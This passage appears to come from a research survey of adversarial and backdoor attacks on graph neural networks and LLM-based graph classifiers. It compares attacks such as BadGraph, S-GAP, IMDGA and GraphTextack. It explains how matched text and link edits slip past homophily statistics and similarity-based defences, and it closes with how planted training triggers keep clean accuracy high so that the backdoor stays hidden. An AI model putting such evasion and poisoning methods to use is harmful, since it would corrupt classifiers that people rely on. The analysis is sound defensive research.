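S-GAP was also more effective than BadGraph in all twelve combinations of model and dataset in this setting. On Cora, BadGraph changed between 19% and 22% of the right answers, and S-GAP changed between 45% and 51%. The gap was much smaller for RGLM on Arxiv, where BadGraph changed 21.54% and S-GAP changed 23.45%.

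BadGraph did not always beat older attacks that can't generate text. Nettack, which makes small changes to a target's links and numerical features, succeeded against LLaGA on Cora 38.28% of the time, twice as often as BadGraph. Against RGLM on the same dataset, Nettack succeeded 28.36% of the time and BadGraph 21.22%. So an attack without new text can do more damage than matched edits, at least against a model that depends heavily on its graph tokens.

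In a second setting, S-GAP adds one new node with up to two links and leaves all existing texts and links unchanged. Its success rate in this setting was between 0.58% and 12.69%. It was still the strongest attack tested, but most of its success in the main setting clearly came from editing the target itself.

To find out which parts of S-GAP matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the average success rates over the three models:

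| Version of S-GAP | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 48.3% | 51.2% |
| Without the shared plan | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| Without scores from the surrogate | 29.7% | 23.2% |
| Without written feedback | 29.1% | 22.3% |

Removing the plan halves the success rate, but on PubMed so does removing the scores or the feedback. The plan also does more than match the text edits to the link edits. Without it, the joint attack on TEA-GLM succeeded 26.59% of the time on Cora, well below the text-only version's 41.71%, so the plan probably also helps S-GAP write more misleading texts. BadGraph's anchor test isolates the effect of matching better, because it keeps both kinds of edits and changes only whether they share an anchor.

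Li and colleagues also judged S-GAP's new links more plausible than those of rival methods, but more plausible links don't necessarily do more damage.

### Links as a second attempt

In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present IMDGA, an attack that coordinates the edits by changing words first and deleting links only if the new text fails to change the target's predicted class. It queries the model for predictions but needs no access to its parameters. Most of the models they attacked were GNNs that used features from a language model.

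IMDGA finds the important words by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the predictions for the target and its neighbours change. It averages these changes to estimate each word's contribution, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. A language model trained to fill in missing words then suggests replacements. IMDGA ranks these by how close they bring the attacked model's two most likely classes, for both the target and its neighbours, and by whether they change a predicted class.

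If the target's predicted class doesn't change, IMDGA searches for nearby nodes that seem vulnerable, such as those with few links or uncertain predictions. It estimates how much each link around them supports the current predictions and deletes the most important ones. It never adds a link to a node from another class. Its edits together weaken the evidence for the right class, but they don't have to favor the same wrong class, so they aren't matched edits in the sense used here.

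Fan and colleagues tested simpler versions of the attack on a GNN with SBERT features. The table gives the share of the model's correct predictions that each version made incorrect.

| Version of IMDGA | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.78% | 94.86% | 85.47% |
| No link deletion | 66.12% | 62.47% | 59.21% |
| Random words, no link deletion | 29.54% | 32.89% | 23.76% |
| Simpler choice of replacements, no link deletion | 36.97% | 41.21% | 32.84% |

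When Fan and colleagues simplified the text edits in the last two versions, they also left out link deletion. Those versions should therefore be compared with the one that lacks only link deletion. By that comparison, choosing words at random instead of by their contribution lowered the success rate on Cora by about 37 points. The 62-point drop from the complete attack also includes the effect of leaving out link deletion.

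On Cora, text edits alone failed on 33.88% of the targets. Adding link deletion raised the success rate by 25.66 points, so it changed the predictions for about three quarters of those targets. This would be expected if predictions change only past a threshold, since the edited text may already have brought many of these targets close to a different class.

The results include no version of IMDGA that only deletes links, so they can't show whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. On Cora, the joint effect would exceed the sum only if link deletion alone succeeded on fewer than 25.66% of the targets. It might well succeed on more, because it would probably work on some of the same targets as the text edits.

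### Searching for combinations

GraphTextack (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) is a poisoning attack on LLM-enhanced GNNs that uses a search to find combinations of text and links that work. The attacker adds new nodes to the graph before training and leaves the existing texts and links unchanged. The attack aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph, without choosing particular targets.

Each candidate in GraphTextack's search specifies which existing nodes a new node links to and which class its text should resemble. The new node gets numerical text features drawn from existing nodes of that class rather than newly written text. The search starts with 30 random candidates and improves them for up to 50 rounds. Each round keeps the best candidates, combines the links of one with some of the links of another, takes the class from either, and makes occasional random changes.

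A candidate's score depends on how much the new node changes the model's confidence about nodes within two links, and on how central the new node is in the graph. The text and links are therefore scored together, but they don't have to share an anchor or a class. The best combination could be a node from one class linked to nodes from another, which would give those nodes a misleading neighbour.

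GraphTextack, which searches over text and links together, usually did the most damage, but often by a small margin. On Cora, it lowered the accuracy of OFA, a GNN-based model, from 80.95% to 62.02% by adding new nodes equal to 5% of the graph. A version of Nettack adapted to add nodes lowered it to 62.59%. On WikiCS, WTGIA, an earlier attack that adds nodes with generated text, did slightly more damage than GraphTextack, leaving an accuracy of 60.95% compared with 61.35%.

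Ma and colleagues also tested the attack with parts of its search removed. On WikiCS, leaving out the change in confidence weakened the attack, raising the accuracy after it from 61.35% to 66.83%. Leaving out centrality raised the accuracy only to 61.97%. None of these tests fixes the text while the search varies the links, or fixes the links while it varies the text, so they can't show how much the attack gains from combining the two.

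Ma and colleagues compare GraphTextack with attacks that change only text or only links. On Cora, the strongest of three text attacks reduced OFA's accuracy to 74.36%, and a link attack, PRBCD, reduced it to 74.75% by changing 5% of the links. But the attacks differ in more than whether they combine text and links. If the 5% budget counts nodes, GraphTextack would have added about 135 nodes to Cora. With the average of four links each, these nodes would have brought about 540 new links, twice as many as PRBCD changed.

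### Whether to split a fixed budget

None of the comparisons of joint and separate losses show whether an attacker with a fixed budget should split it between text and links or use it all on one, because the joint attack gets the budgets of both separate attacks. For example, BadGraph's link-only version makes two link edits, while the full version makes the same two and also rewrites the title.

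Ma and colleagues claim that dividing the budget is always better. Their argument approximates the accuracy lost to a small attack as

$$\Delta \approx L_E d_E + L_X d_X + \gamma\, d_E d_X$$

where $d_E$ and $d_X$ are the sizes of the link and text changes, and $L_E$ and $L_X$ measure the model's sensitivity to each. The last term is the interaction between them, and they assume that $\gamma$ is positive. They conclude that the best joint attack does more damage than the best attack on either source alone. If the joint attack can use both budgets, this follows even when $\gamma$ is zero, because the second edit adds some damage of its own. It is also a weaker claim than BadGraph's, which compares the joint loss with the sum.

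They add that a joint attack does more damage under any fixed total budget, but their formula doesn't support this. Suppose that the total budget is 1, the model's sensitivity to links is 3, its sensitivity to text is 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. Spending everything on links gives a loss of 3. Dividing the budget equally gives 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 2.25. With a total budget of $B$, dividing it is better only if

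$$\gamma B > |L_E - L_X|$$

When the budget is small, the left side is small, so the attacker should use only the source the model is more sensitive to, unless the two sensitivities are nearly equal.

The same caution applies to the averaging example. Swapping one neighbour and rewriting the text lowers the average to −0.17, while swapping both neighbours and leaving the text alone lowers it to (1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or −0.33. If rewriting the text takes the attacker as much effort as swapping a neighbour, the attack on links alone is stronger, even though the joint attack does more damage than the total from making its two edits separately.

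A fair test of BadGraph would therefore compare it with a stronger attack on either the text or the links alone. Against a GNN, that attack could change four links and leave the title as it is. Against a language model such as DeepSeek-V3, it could rewrite all the text without changing the links. The attack budgets would need a common unit, such as the one suggested in the previous section.

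## Why can such attacks go unnoticed?

Researchers may call an attack stealthy because it makes few edits, hardly changes the graph's statistics, or adds text and links that a reader would find plausible. An attack can meet one of these criteria but not another. Linking the blind-separation paper to one on genetic programming is a single edit and barely affects Cora's statistics, but someone who reads both titles may wonder why one cites the other. A rewritten abstract may be fluent even though every sentence in it is new.

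### Why attackers try to preserve homophily

Early attacks on GNNs often tried to preserve the degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, pointed out that this is a weak requirement. Shuffling the features among the nodes changes no degrees but produces a graph with a completely different meaning. They proposed that an attack should also preserve homophily. Because an attacker doesn't know every node's class, they measured it by the similarity of features:

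$$h_u = \cos\left(X_u,\ \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, X_j\right)$$

$X_u$ holds the features of node $u$, $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours and $d_u$ is its number of links. The value is close to 1 when a node's features resemble the weighted sum of its neighbours' features.

Chen, Yang and colleagues studied injection attacks, which add new nodes and leave the existing ones unchanged. Adjusting a new node's features to do the most harm makes the node less similar to its target, so a defence can cut links between dissimilar nodes. On Cora, the best defence of this kind still scored 83.08% under a simple injection attack, compared with 85.74% on clean data. When the researchers changed the attack's objective to reward similarity between new nodes and their neighbours, the score fell to 52.60%, but the attack did less damage to GNNs without a defence.

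They call an attack "homophily unnoticeable" if the distribution of $h_u$ over all nodes shifts by no more than a chosen limit. In practice, they checked this by running the defences. This is a stricter test because a defence that examines every link can find a single false one, even though that link hardly changes a distribution over thousands of nodes.

*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) describes a later attack that also aims to go unnoticed. It generates new nodes that resemble the existing ones, and uses the target model's answers to queries instead of a surrogate model.

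### BadGraph's homophily bound

Chen and colleagues adopt this definition of homophily to argue that BadGraph is stealthy. They give the following bound:

$$|H(G') - H(G)| \le C_1 \Delta_E + C_2\, \delta_S, \qquad \delta_S = L_\Phi\, \tau(b_S)$$

$H(G)$ and $H(G')$ are the homophily of the whole graph before and after the attack. $\Delta_E$ is the number of link changes divided by the number of links. $\delta_S$ is the furthest that the text edits can move a target's vector. It is the product of $\tau(b_S)$, which describes how large a change in meaning the edits can cause within their budget $b_S$, and $L_\Phi$, which limits how far the text encoder $\Phi$ can move a text's vector for a change of a given size. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants that depend on the graph and the similarity measure.

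This bound doesn't depend on the anchor. Random edits with the same budgets satisfy it just as matched ones do, so it can't explain why matching would make an attack harder to notice.

The text term also conflicts with the shortcut theory. Chen and colleagues call the bound tight because they assume that the text edits move the target's vector only slightly, but under their theory the edits bring it close to the vector of a very different node. Average homophily may still change little because the attacker edits few nodes, but the text term doesn't include the share of nodes edited.

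They tested the claim on Arxiv, with DeepSeek-V3 as the target model:

| Papers attacked | Edge homophily | Node homophily | Accuracy | Link changes as a share of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8184 | 0.4257 | 64.6% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.8183 | 0.4292 | 23.4% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.8182 | 0.4317 | 22.9% | 0.17% |
| 1,500 | 0.8181 | 0.4316 | 22.6% | 0.26% |

Edge homophily, which averages over links instead of nodes, fell by only 0.0003 while accuracy collapsed. But it could hardly have fallen further. BadGraph deletes one link and adds one for each target, so the graph keeps its 1,166,243 links. If each link has a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 when both papers share a class and 0 otherwise, then 1,000 swaps can change the average by at most

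$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}166{,}243} \approx 0.0009$$

For 1,500 targets, the limit is about 0.0013. The same limits would apply to an attacker who deliberately replaced links within fields with links between fields. If the score depends on text similarity, a new title also affects the target's other links, but 1,000 papers with the average of about 14 links each would still involve only 1.2% of the links in the graph.

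Average node homophily rose by 0.0035 for the first 500 targets. Across Arxiv's 169,343 papers, that adds up to about 593, or more than 1 per target, but a target that started at the average of 0.43 could gain at most 0.57. Either the edits also raised the homophily of many neighbouring papers, or the average covers only part of the graph. The stable average may therefore hide large changes around the targets.

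### Global statistics and local checks

Suppose a target has four neighbours, all from its own class. After BadGraph swaps one of them for the anchor, the share of neighbours from the target's class falls from 1.00 to 0.75. The same swap changes edge homophily on Arxiv by less than 0.000001. A detector that examines each neighbourhood separately is therefore much more likely to find the swap than one that calculates a single average over the whole graph.

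In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how large an attack can be before global statistics reveal it. They compared Cora before and after an attack using standard statistical tests on node degrees, on how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and on node homophily. Their attacker generated more false links than needed and then chose the ones that changed the statistic least. None of the tests gave a significant result until the false links exceeded 10% of the original number of links. In a related experiment, choosing links this way lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and reduced the attack's damage by at most two percentage points.

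BadGraph's edits on Arxiv are far below that level. Cora would be a harder test, because editing all of the roughly 270 target papers at once would change about 10% of the links. Chen and colleagues chart the distribution of similarity between linked papers in Cora. WTGIA, which injects new nodes with generated text, changes this distribution visibly, while BadGraph changes it much less.

Jo and colleagues instead train a GNN to score each link by how likely it is to be false. They measure how well these scores separate false links from real ones, which doesn't require many false links. Their scorer beat eleven other detectors in 23 of 28 comparisons. But they concentrate on attacks that leave the nodes' features unchanged, so the results don't show whether a matching title would hide a false link.

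For example, suppose a paper and its four neighbours each have the text vector (1, 0), and the anchor has (0, 1). The attacker's new title has the vector (0.6, 0.8). The table gives the cosine similarity between the paper and its neighbours after different edits. In the last row, the attacker links the paper to a third field, unrelated to the paper's or the anchor's.

| Edit | Three remaining neighbours, each | Fourth neighbour | Average |
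|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Link to the anchor | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| New title | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| New title, link to the anchor | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| New title, link to a third field | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.45 |

A defence that cuts links with a similarity below 0.5 removes the false link if the title is unchanged or points to another field, but it removes nothing after matched edits. A defence that cuts the least similar links would remove real links before the false one. Matching therefore helps to hide a false link from a local check, although the homophily bound can't show this.

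Something similar may have happened to RUNG, a GNN that reduces the weight of suspicious links. With SBERT features, BadGraph lowered its accuracy on Cora from 85.45% to 35.11%, while random link changes lowered it only to 78.07%. An undefended GCN with the same features did better under BadGraph, with 56.00% accuracy. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the new titles and the link changes separately against RUNG, so the titles alone may have caused much of the drop.

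Even a good local detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 false links to Arxiv, and a detector flags 90% of false links and 1% of real ones. It would flag 900 false links and about 11,650 real ones, so 93% of its alarms would be wrong. It also couldn't flag links the attacker deleted, because they are no longer in the graph. A defender with an earlier copy of the graph could find every edit by comparing the two versions, but in a network that changes every day, the edits would be mixed with legitimate changes.

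### Why readable text can weaken an attack

Injected nodes raise a different problem because the attacker has to write their text from scratch. Earlier injection attacks avoided this by adding numerical features directly. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) developed an attack called WTGIA and investigated what happens when the attacker must supply actual text.

A GCN on Cora whose features came from a language model was 87.19% accurate before any attack. The best attack on the numerical features reduced this to 31.14%. Converting harmful features back into text produced incoherent writing and left accuracy at about 66% or higher. Misleading but readable papers written by GPT-3.5 never reduced accuracy below 80%.

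WTGIA is a compromise. It selects a set of harmful words and asks a language model to write a text that contains them. Lei, Hu and colleagues prove how many foreign words such a text can contain without looking too different from its target. If the target uses $k$ words from the vocabulary, the new text may use at most $m$, and their cosine similarity must exceed $c$, then the maximum number of words from other classes is

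$$b_{\max} = \max\left(\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \rfloor,\ 0\right)$$

This follows from the definition of cosine similarity. If two texts with $m$ and $k$ vocabulary words share $a$ of them, their similarity is $a/\sqrt{mk}$. To exceed a required similarity $c$, they must share more than $c\sqrt{mk}$ words, but the remaining words can come from anywhere. For a target with 16 words and a required similarity of 0.2, a new text with 9 vocabulary words can include 6 that are not in the target, a text with 16 can include 12, and a text with 36 can include 31. Longer texts therefore allow more harm at the same required similarity.

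A language model can fit only so many required words into a short, readable text. As the list of required words grew, the model left out more of them, and the attack eventually became weaker. On Cora and CiteSeer, the attack worked best with about 10% of the 500-word vocabulary. Requiring the text to stay on one of the dataset's topics made it less suspicious but also less harmful.

The result also depended on the model under attack. WTGIA lowered the accuracy of a GCN with word features on Cora from 86.48% to about 48%, but accuracy stayed at about 78% with language-model features.

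This trade-off may be weaker for attacks that edit the target itself. BadGraph's new titles are readable, and they alone lower DeepSeek-V3's score on Cora by 46 points. A new title directly replaces the evidence about the target, whereas an injected paper can affect the target only as a neighbour. The new title may also change the correct answer.

### How plausible are the false links?

Li and colleagues tested whether false links make sense to a reader, with a language model as the reader. The model rated links from 1 to 6 on the basis of the texts at both ends, and a rating of 5 or 6 counted as highly plausible. The table shows the share of highly plausible links when attackers could edit existing nodes:

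| Source of the links | Cora | PubMed | Arxiv | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 66.88% | 87.12% | 63.90% | 52.43% |
| Nettack | 4.89% | 6.35% | 29.00% | 4.48% |
| PRBCD | 2.77% | 4.44% | 0.50% | 0.15% |
| WTGIA | 0.81% | 12.66% | 0.30% | 0.42% |
| BadGraph | 41.61% | 46.53% | 24.47% | 22.56% |
| S-GAP | 44.92% | 46.90% | 42.05% | 35.30% |

Two other attacks in the comparison, Mettack and ATAG-LLM, scored below 10% on every dataset. S-GAP scored highest among the attacks but below the original graph. Its lead over BadGraph was large on Arxiv and negligible on PubMed. BadGraph by design links the target to a very dissimilar node, so its fairly high ratings are probably due in large part to the rewritten text.

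In the injection setting, S-GAP's share ranged from 26.78% on Products to 69.43% on Cora. The Cora figure is slightly higher than the share for Cora's real citations. BadGraph's share never exceeded 1.88% in this setting, but it was designed to edit existing nodes, so this comparison is weak evidence about its normal use.

The test leaves out some attacks that combine text and links, including IMDGA and GraphTextack, and Li and colleagues give no ratings for G2A2C, another injection attack. IMDGA only deletes links, so there are no new links to rate. Fan and colleagues claim that IMDGA is stealthy partly because its word substitutions fit the context.

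The ratings also come from a language model instead of people. The model rated a third of Cora's real citations and almost half of the links in Products below the top category, so a low rating is weak evidence that a link is false.

### Does coherence help an attack succeed?

Li and colleagues argue that GraphLLMs ignore senseless links. If so, coherence should make an attack more effective as well as harder to notice. To test this, they removed each attack's link edits rated 1 or 2 and kept its text edits. Several rival attacks became much weaker on Cora, while S-GAP kept at least 85% of its success rate. Text edits alone had achieved about half of S-GAP's success rate on Cora, so the remaining links probably contributed.

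This filter is unrealistic as a defence because it is given the list of links the attacker changed. A real defender would have to rate every link and would remove some genuine ones by mistake. Removing the implausible links added by rival attacks changed the results, so those links did affect the models.

Other results suggest that the plausibility of an attack's links is only loosely related to its success rate. Fewer than 5% of Nettack's links on Cora were highly plausible, yet Nettack succeeded against LLaGA twice as often as BadGraph did. On PubMed, BadGraph and S-GAP had nearly the same share of plausible links, but BadGraph succeeded against LLaGA 26.30% of the time and S-GAP 49.01%. S-GAP's injected nodes on Cora had the most plausible links but succeeded at most 7.07% of the time.

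The ratings also leave out the rest of the neighbourhood. A new title can make the blind-separation paper fit a citation of genetic programming, but its other neighbours are still about unsupervised learning. In the example with four neighbours, matched edits raise the false link's similarity from 0 to 0.8 and lower each remaining link's similarity from 1 to 0.6. A reader who sees only the paper and its new neighbour may find nothing odd, but seeing all four neighbours may reveal that three no longer fit.

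An attacker could remove this conflict by replacing more neighbours. Replacing two of the four raises the average similarity from 0.65 to 0.70, and replacing all four raises it to 0.80. But replacing all four requires a larger attack, with eight link edits instead of two. The exception is a paper with a single link, where deleting that link and adding one to the anchor leaves no old neighbour that conflicts with the new title.

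## Has the model been fooled, or has the right answer changed?

An adversarial example should change a model's answer without changing the correct one. With images, people can check this by looking at the picture before and after the attack. This is harder to check for a paper in a citation network, because the attacker has edited the evidence of which field the paper belongs to. If the blind-separation paper gets a title about genetic programming and all new neighbours, nothing in the data still indicates that its field is neural networks. A model that answers "genetic algorithms" has arguably classified the data correctly.

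BadGraph doesn't go that far, but each of its edits weakens the case for the original field. The language model's stated reason for deleting the closest citation was that the two papers share a problem and a theoretical foundation, which makes that link some of the best evidence available. Chen and colleagues describe the deletion as weakening the support for the original label. For the text, they prompt for "a new paper", and because the models see only a Cora paper's title, the edit more or less produces one.

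### What the attack papers checked

Chen and colleagues do not report asking people to read the edited papers and name their fields. They score every answer against the original label. Instead of relabelling the papers, they limit the number of edits and report homophily statistics, both of which describe how much the graph changed. They also present the case study to explain why the edits should mislead a model. Even so, a reader might put an edited paper in a different field from its original label.

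Fan and colleagues did use human readers to assess the quality of IMDGA's writing. Three trained students read the edited texts in a random, blind order and rated each from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and grammar. IMDGA's texts averaged 3.57 on Cora, compared with 3.25 to 3.49 for three rival text attacks. The students were not asked to name each paper's field, which would have tested whether the edits had changed the right answer.

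Fan and colleagues also report an average similarity of 0.955 between the original and edited Cora texts, measured with a language model. Similarity is more relevant than fluency, but a few words can decide a paper's field. For example, replacing "neural" with "genetic" throughout an abstract could change its field while leaving most of the text unchanged.

ZeroGAR's false texts are meant not to fit the node's category, but Zhang and colleagues still score the model's answers against the original labels. They report no human check in their main text. If the rewriting works as intended, only the node's neighbours still support the original label.

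### A graph with a known best answer

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, replaced the human reader with a reference classifier, whose answer counts as correct both before and after an edit. By their definition, an edit is adversarial for a model at a given node if three conditions hold:

- The model and the reference classifier agree on the clean graph.
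- The reference classifier gives the same answer after the edit.
- The model's answer changes.

No perfect reference classifier exists for real data, so they generated graphs for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. Their generator, a contextual stochastic block model, assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability. It then draws the node's features, which play the role of text, from a bell curve centred on its class. The distance between the two centres, $K$, is measured in standard deviations and determines how informative the features are. Finally, the generator links each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. With 1,000 nodes, each node has about four links on average, as in Cora.

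Gosch and colleagues then added links from each test node to nodes of the other class. The last four columns of the table give the share of test nodes whose best answer changed.

| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and links | 1 link added | 2 links added | 4 links added | Node's number of links, plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
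| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

These figures are shares of nodes, not of all the edits that a budget permits. Other edits within the same budget can leave the best answer unchanged, and Gosch and colleagues found genuine adversarial examples among them. But when links provide much of the evidence, even a small budget lets an attacker change the right answer for many nodes. Gosch and colleagues also proved that, on these graphs, the quickest way to change it is to remove links within the node's class and add links to the other class. BadGraph aims to make one edit of each kind.

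Stable graph statistics can't rule out that the right answer has changed. An attacker can destroy a graph's homophily without changing any node's number of links by repeatedly swapping endpoints between a link within class A and a link within class B.

Gosch and colleagues make a similar but informal argument about homophily measured by features. In a large graph, some nodes of the other class happen to have features much like the target's. Linking the target to them hardly changes the measured similarity but changes the best answer. BadGraph's stable homophily is therefore weak evidence that its targets kept their true class.

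### Robustness that goes too far

Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if an edit changes the best answer there but the model keeps its old one. In the extreme case, a model that gives every node the same answer has no adversarial examples, because no edit can change its answer. But it is over-robust at every node where it was right before an edit changed the best answer.

To measure this, they count how many link changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's number of links, and average over the nodes. They then repeat the calculation, counting only changes that preserve the best answer. If $R(f)$ is the first average for model $f$ and $R(f,g)$ is the second, with $g$ as the reference classifier, the over-robust share is

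$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

A model that withstands four changes where the best answer withstands only three has an over-robust share of a quarter.

All the GNNs tested were over-robust when links mattered. With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to each node's number of links, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack, which adds links to nodes of the other class with similar features. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which passes the known labels along the links, reduced the share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy.

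On Cora-ML, a real citation network, the median GCN prediction for a paper with a single link stayed the same through more than ten link changes. This looks like over-robustness, but Gosch and colleagues can only conjecture it because the best classifier for this data isn't known.

They found that under strong attacks, the usual robustness measure ranked models in the same order as the corrected one, although under weak attacks the order could change considerably. They also proved that, for a node newly added to a labelled graph, the best possible classifier is neither fooled nor over-robust, so robustness in this sense doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

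BadGraph, IMDGA and ZeroGAR, which all came later, count a prediction that differs from the original label as an error. Gosch and colleagues edited only links.

### Applying the test to text and links

The same test works for text if the strength of its evidence is known. The simplified Cora from the first section had two equally common classes, and each link multiplied or divided the odds by 4. On a logarithmic scale, each neighbour from class A therefore adds $\ln 4 = 1.39$ to the log-odds for A, and each neighbour from class B subtracts 1.39:

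$$\text{log-odds for A} = T + 1.39\,(n_A - n_B)$$

$T$ is the evidence from the text, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of neighbours from each class. The formula leaves out absent links. In the graphs of Gosch and colleagues, each absent link changes the log-odds by only about 0.005, and the effects of absent links to the two classes nearly cancel out.

A node from class A has two neighbours from its own class and text worth +2, for a total of 4.77. The table compares the best answer after several edits with the answer from a model that reads only the text.

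| Edit | Text | Links | Total | Best answer | Text-only answer | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +2.77 | 4.77 | A | A | Right |
| One neighbour swapped | +2 | 0 | 2.00 | A | A | Rightly unmoved |
| Text rewritten | −1 | +2.77 | 1.77 | A | B | Fooled |
| One neighbour swapped, text rewritten | −1 | 0 | −1.00 | B | B | Follows the evidence |
| Both neighbours swapped | +2 | −2.77 | −0.77 | B | A | Over-robust |

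Changing only the text exposes the model's shortcut, because the links still outweigh the new text and so the best answer stays the same. After the matched edits, the text-only model gives the same wrong answer as the best possible classifier, so its error no longer reveals the shortcut. The result also depends on how misleading the text is. If the rewriting had lowered the text's score to −4 instead of −1, the text edit alone would have brought the total to −1.23, making B the best answer even with both neighbours intact.

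### When facts outside the graph fix the class

A good reply to this objection is that in fraud detection or content moderation, facts outside the graph determine the true class. A scammer who writes a respectable profile and connects to honest users is still a scammer. If a classifier approves the account, the attack has succeeded, even if no classifier could have done better with the same data.

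The synthetic graphs work this way too. The generator assigns a node's class before it draws any links, so a link forged later can't change that class. It changes only which class would be more likely if the whole graph were genuine.

A defender who expects forgery should therefore use a different reference classifier. Let A be fraud and B be legitimate in the last row of the table, so that an account with a suspicious profile has swapped both of its fraudulent neighbours for legitimate ones. Assume that 80% of an account's links would normally lead to its own class, but that fraudsters redirect a fifth of their links with other fraudsters to legitimate accounts. A fraudster's link then leads to a legitimate account 36% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest user's link. Each legitimate neighbour is now worth only $\ln(0.8/0.36) = 0.80$ in the account's favour, and the total becomes

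$$2 - 2 \times 0.80 = 0.40$$

The best answer is fraud again, and the text-only model that looked over-robust is right.

In other cases, the correct class does change. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account is now malicious, and a model that keeps classifying it as harmless because of its history is over-robust.

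If someone has tampered with a database, the Cora example is closer to the fraud case, because the real paper is still about blind separation. But if the edited record represents a different paper, as BadGraph's prompt suggests, the old label may no longer apply.

### Which losses point to a shortcut

A harmful attack doesn't necessarily show that the model relied on a shortcut. It can show this only if the edited input still contains evidence that would have led the model to the right answer, had the model used it.

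DeepSeek-V3's drop in accuracy with new titles probably meets this condition. Its accuracy on Cora fell by about 46 points when the titles changed and the links stayed intact, while a GCN given the same titles and links still got 80% right. The original field of most papers could therefore still be identified from their neighbours. If that field remains the correct answer, DeepSeek-V3 failed to use helpful evidence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the GCN was trained on Cora's labels and DeepSeek-V3 was not. It also doesn't show that the links were stronger evidence than the new titles, since a GCN that relies too much on links would keep the original answer even if they weren't.

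Small word changes should give clearer evidence that a model has been fooled, as long as readers still recognise the paper's field. IMDGA's text edits alone overturned about two thirds of a GNN's correct predictions on Cora. The high similarity scores suggest that many of those papers kept their field, but Fan and colleagues set the attack to change 30% of the words, which is enough to change the topic of some papers.

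When false links lower a GNN's accuracy, it is less clear whether the model has been fooled or the right answer has changed. BadGraph's two link edits lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by about nine points. In the synthetic graphs with $K = 2$, where features alone are about as informative as Cora's text was for Xu and colleagues' text-only model, two added links change the best answer for 14.1% of nodes. The comparison is rough because Cora has seven classes instead of two, but it gives no sign that the GCN reacted more strongly than it should have.

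ZeroGAR's largest budgets allow even more change. They exceed the average number of links per node on Cora and CiteSeer, and roughly equal it on Child. Many of the resulting errors could be reasonable responses to a neighbourhood that the attacker has largely replaced. By the same reasoning, a GraphLLM that hardly reacts to such changes may be over-robust, unless there is reason to distrust the links.

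Accuracy losses from matched edits are the hardest to interpret, because the text and the graph now both point to the wrong class. BadGraph's headline result is one such loss, although most of it came from the titles alone. Human relabelling would help, and it would take little work on Cora, which has only about 270 target papers. Readers could choose a field for each edited paper after seeing its title and its neighbours' titles, then do the same for the unedited papers to show how often they are right without an attack. Researchers could then report a model's accuracy separately for the edited papers that readers still place in their original field.

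## Can an attacker plant a shortcut in the training data?

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the easy cue, whereas with ordinary data researchers have to guess which one a model has learned. The attacker inserts a trigger, such as a phrase, into some training texts so that it appears with one target class. Anyone who knows the trigger can then classify the same test nodes with and without it and measure how much the predictions change. The trigger is a constructed shortcut, and the rule the model learns from it is a learned shortcut.

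Papers on backdoors usually report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test nodes with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test nodes without the trigger. An attacker wants a high success rate, and also high clean accuracy so that an ordinary test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

Clean accuracy can stay high because the planted rule hardly ever applies to clean data. Suppose that a share $q$ of ordinary papers contain the trigger by chance, and that the poisoned training data has no other effect. The rule can change the model's answers only for those papers, so

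$$\text{clean accuracy with the backdoor} \ \ge\ \text{clean accuracy without it} - q$$

If one paper in 1,000 contains the trigger phrase, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, but a phrase found in a fifth of all papers could lower it by up to 20 points.

The success rate alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the planted rule. A trigger about genetic programming would push some papers towards genetic algorithms even if the model had trained on clean data. To separate the two effects, researchers can try the same triggers on a model trained without poison. In this invented example, the numbers are the share of papers that each model assigns to the target class:

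| Training data | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 40% |
| Poisoned | 10% | 99% |

The trigger adds 30 points in the clean model and 89 in the poisoned one, so the planted rule accounts for 59 points.

### A backdoor that leaves the links alone

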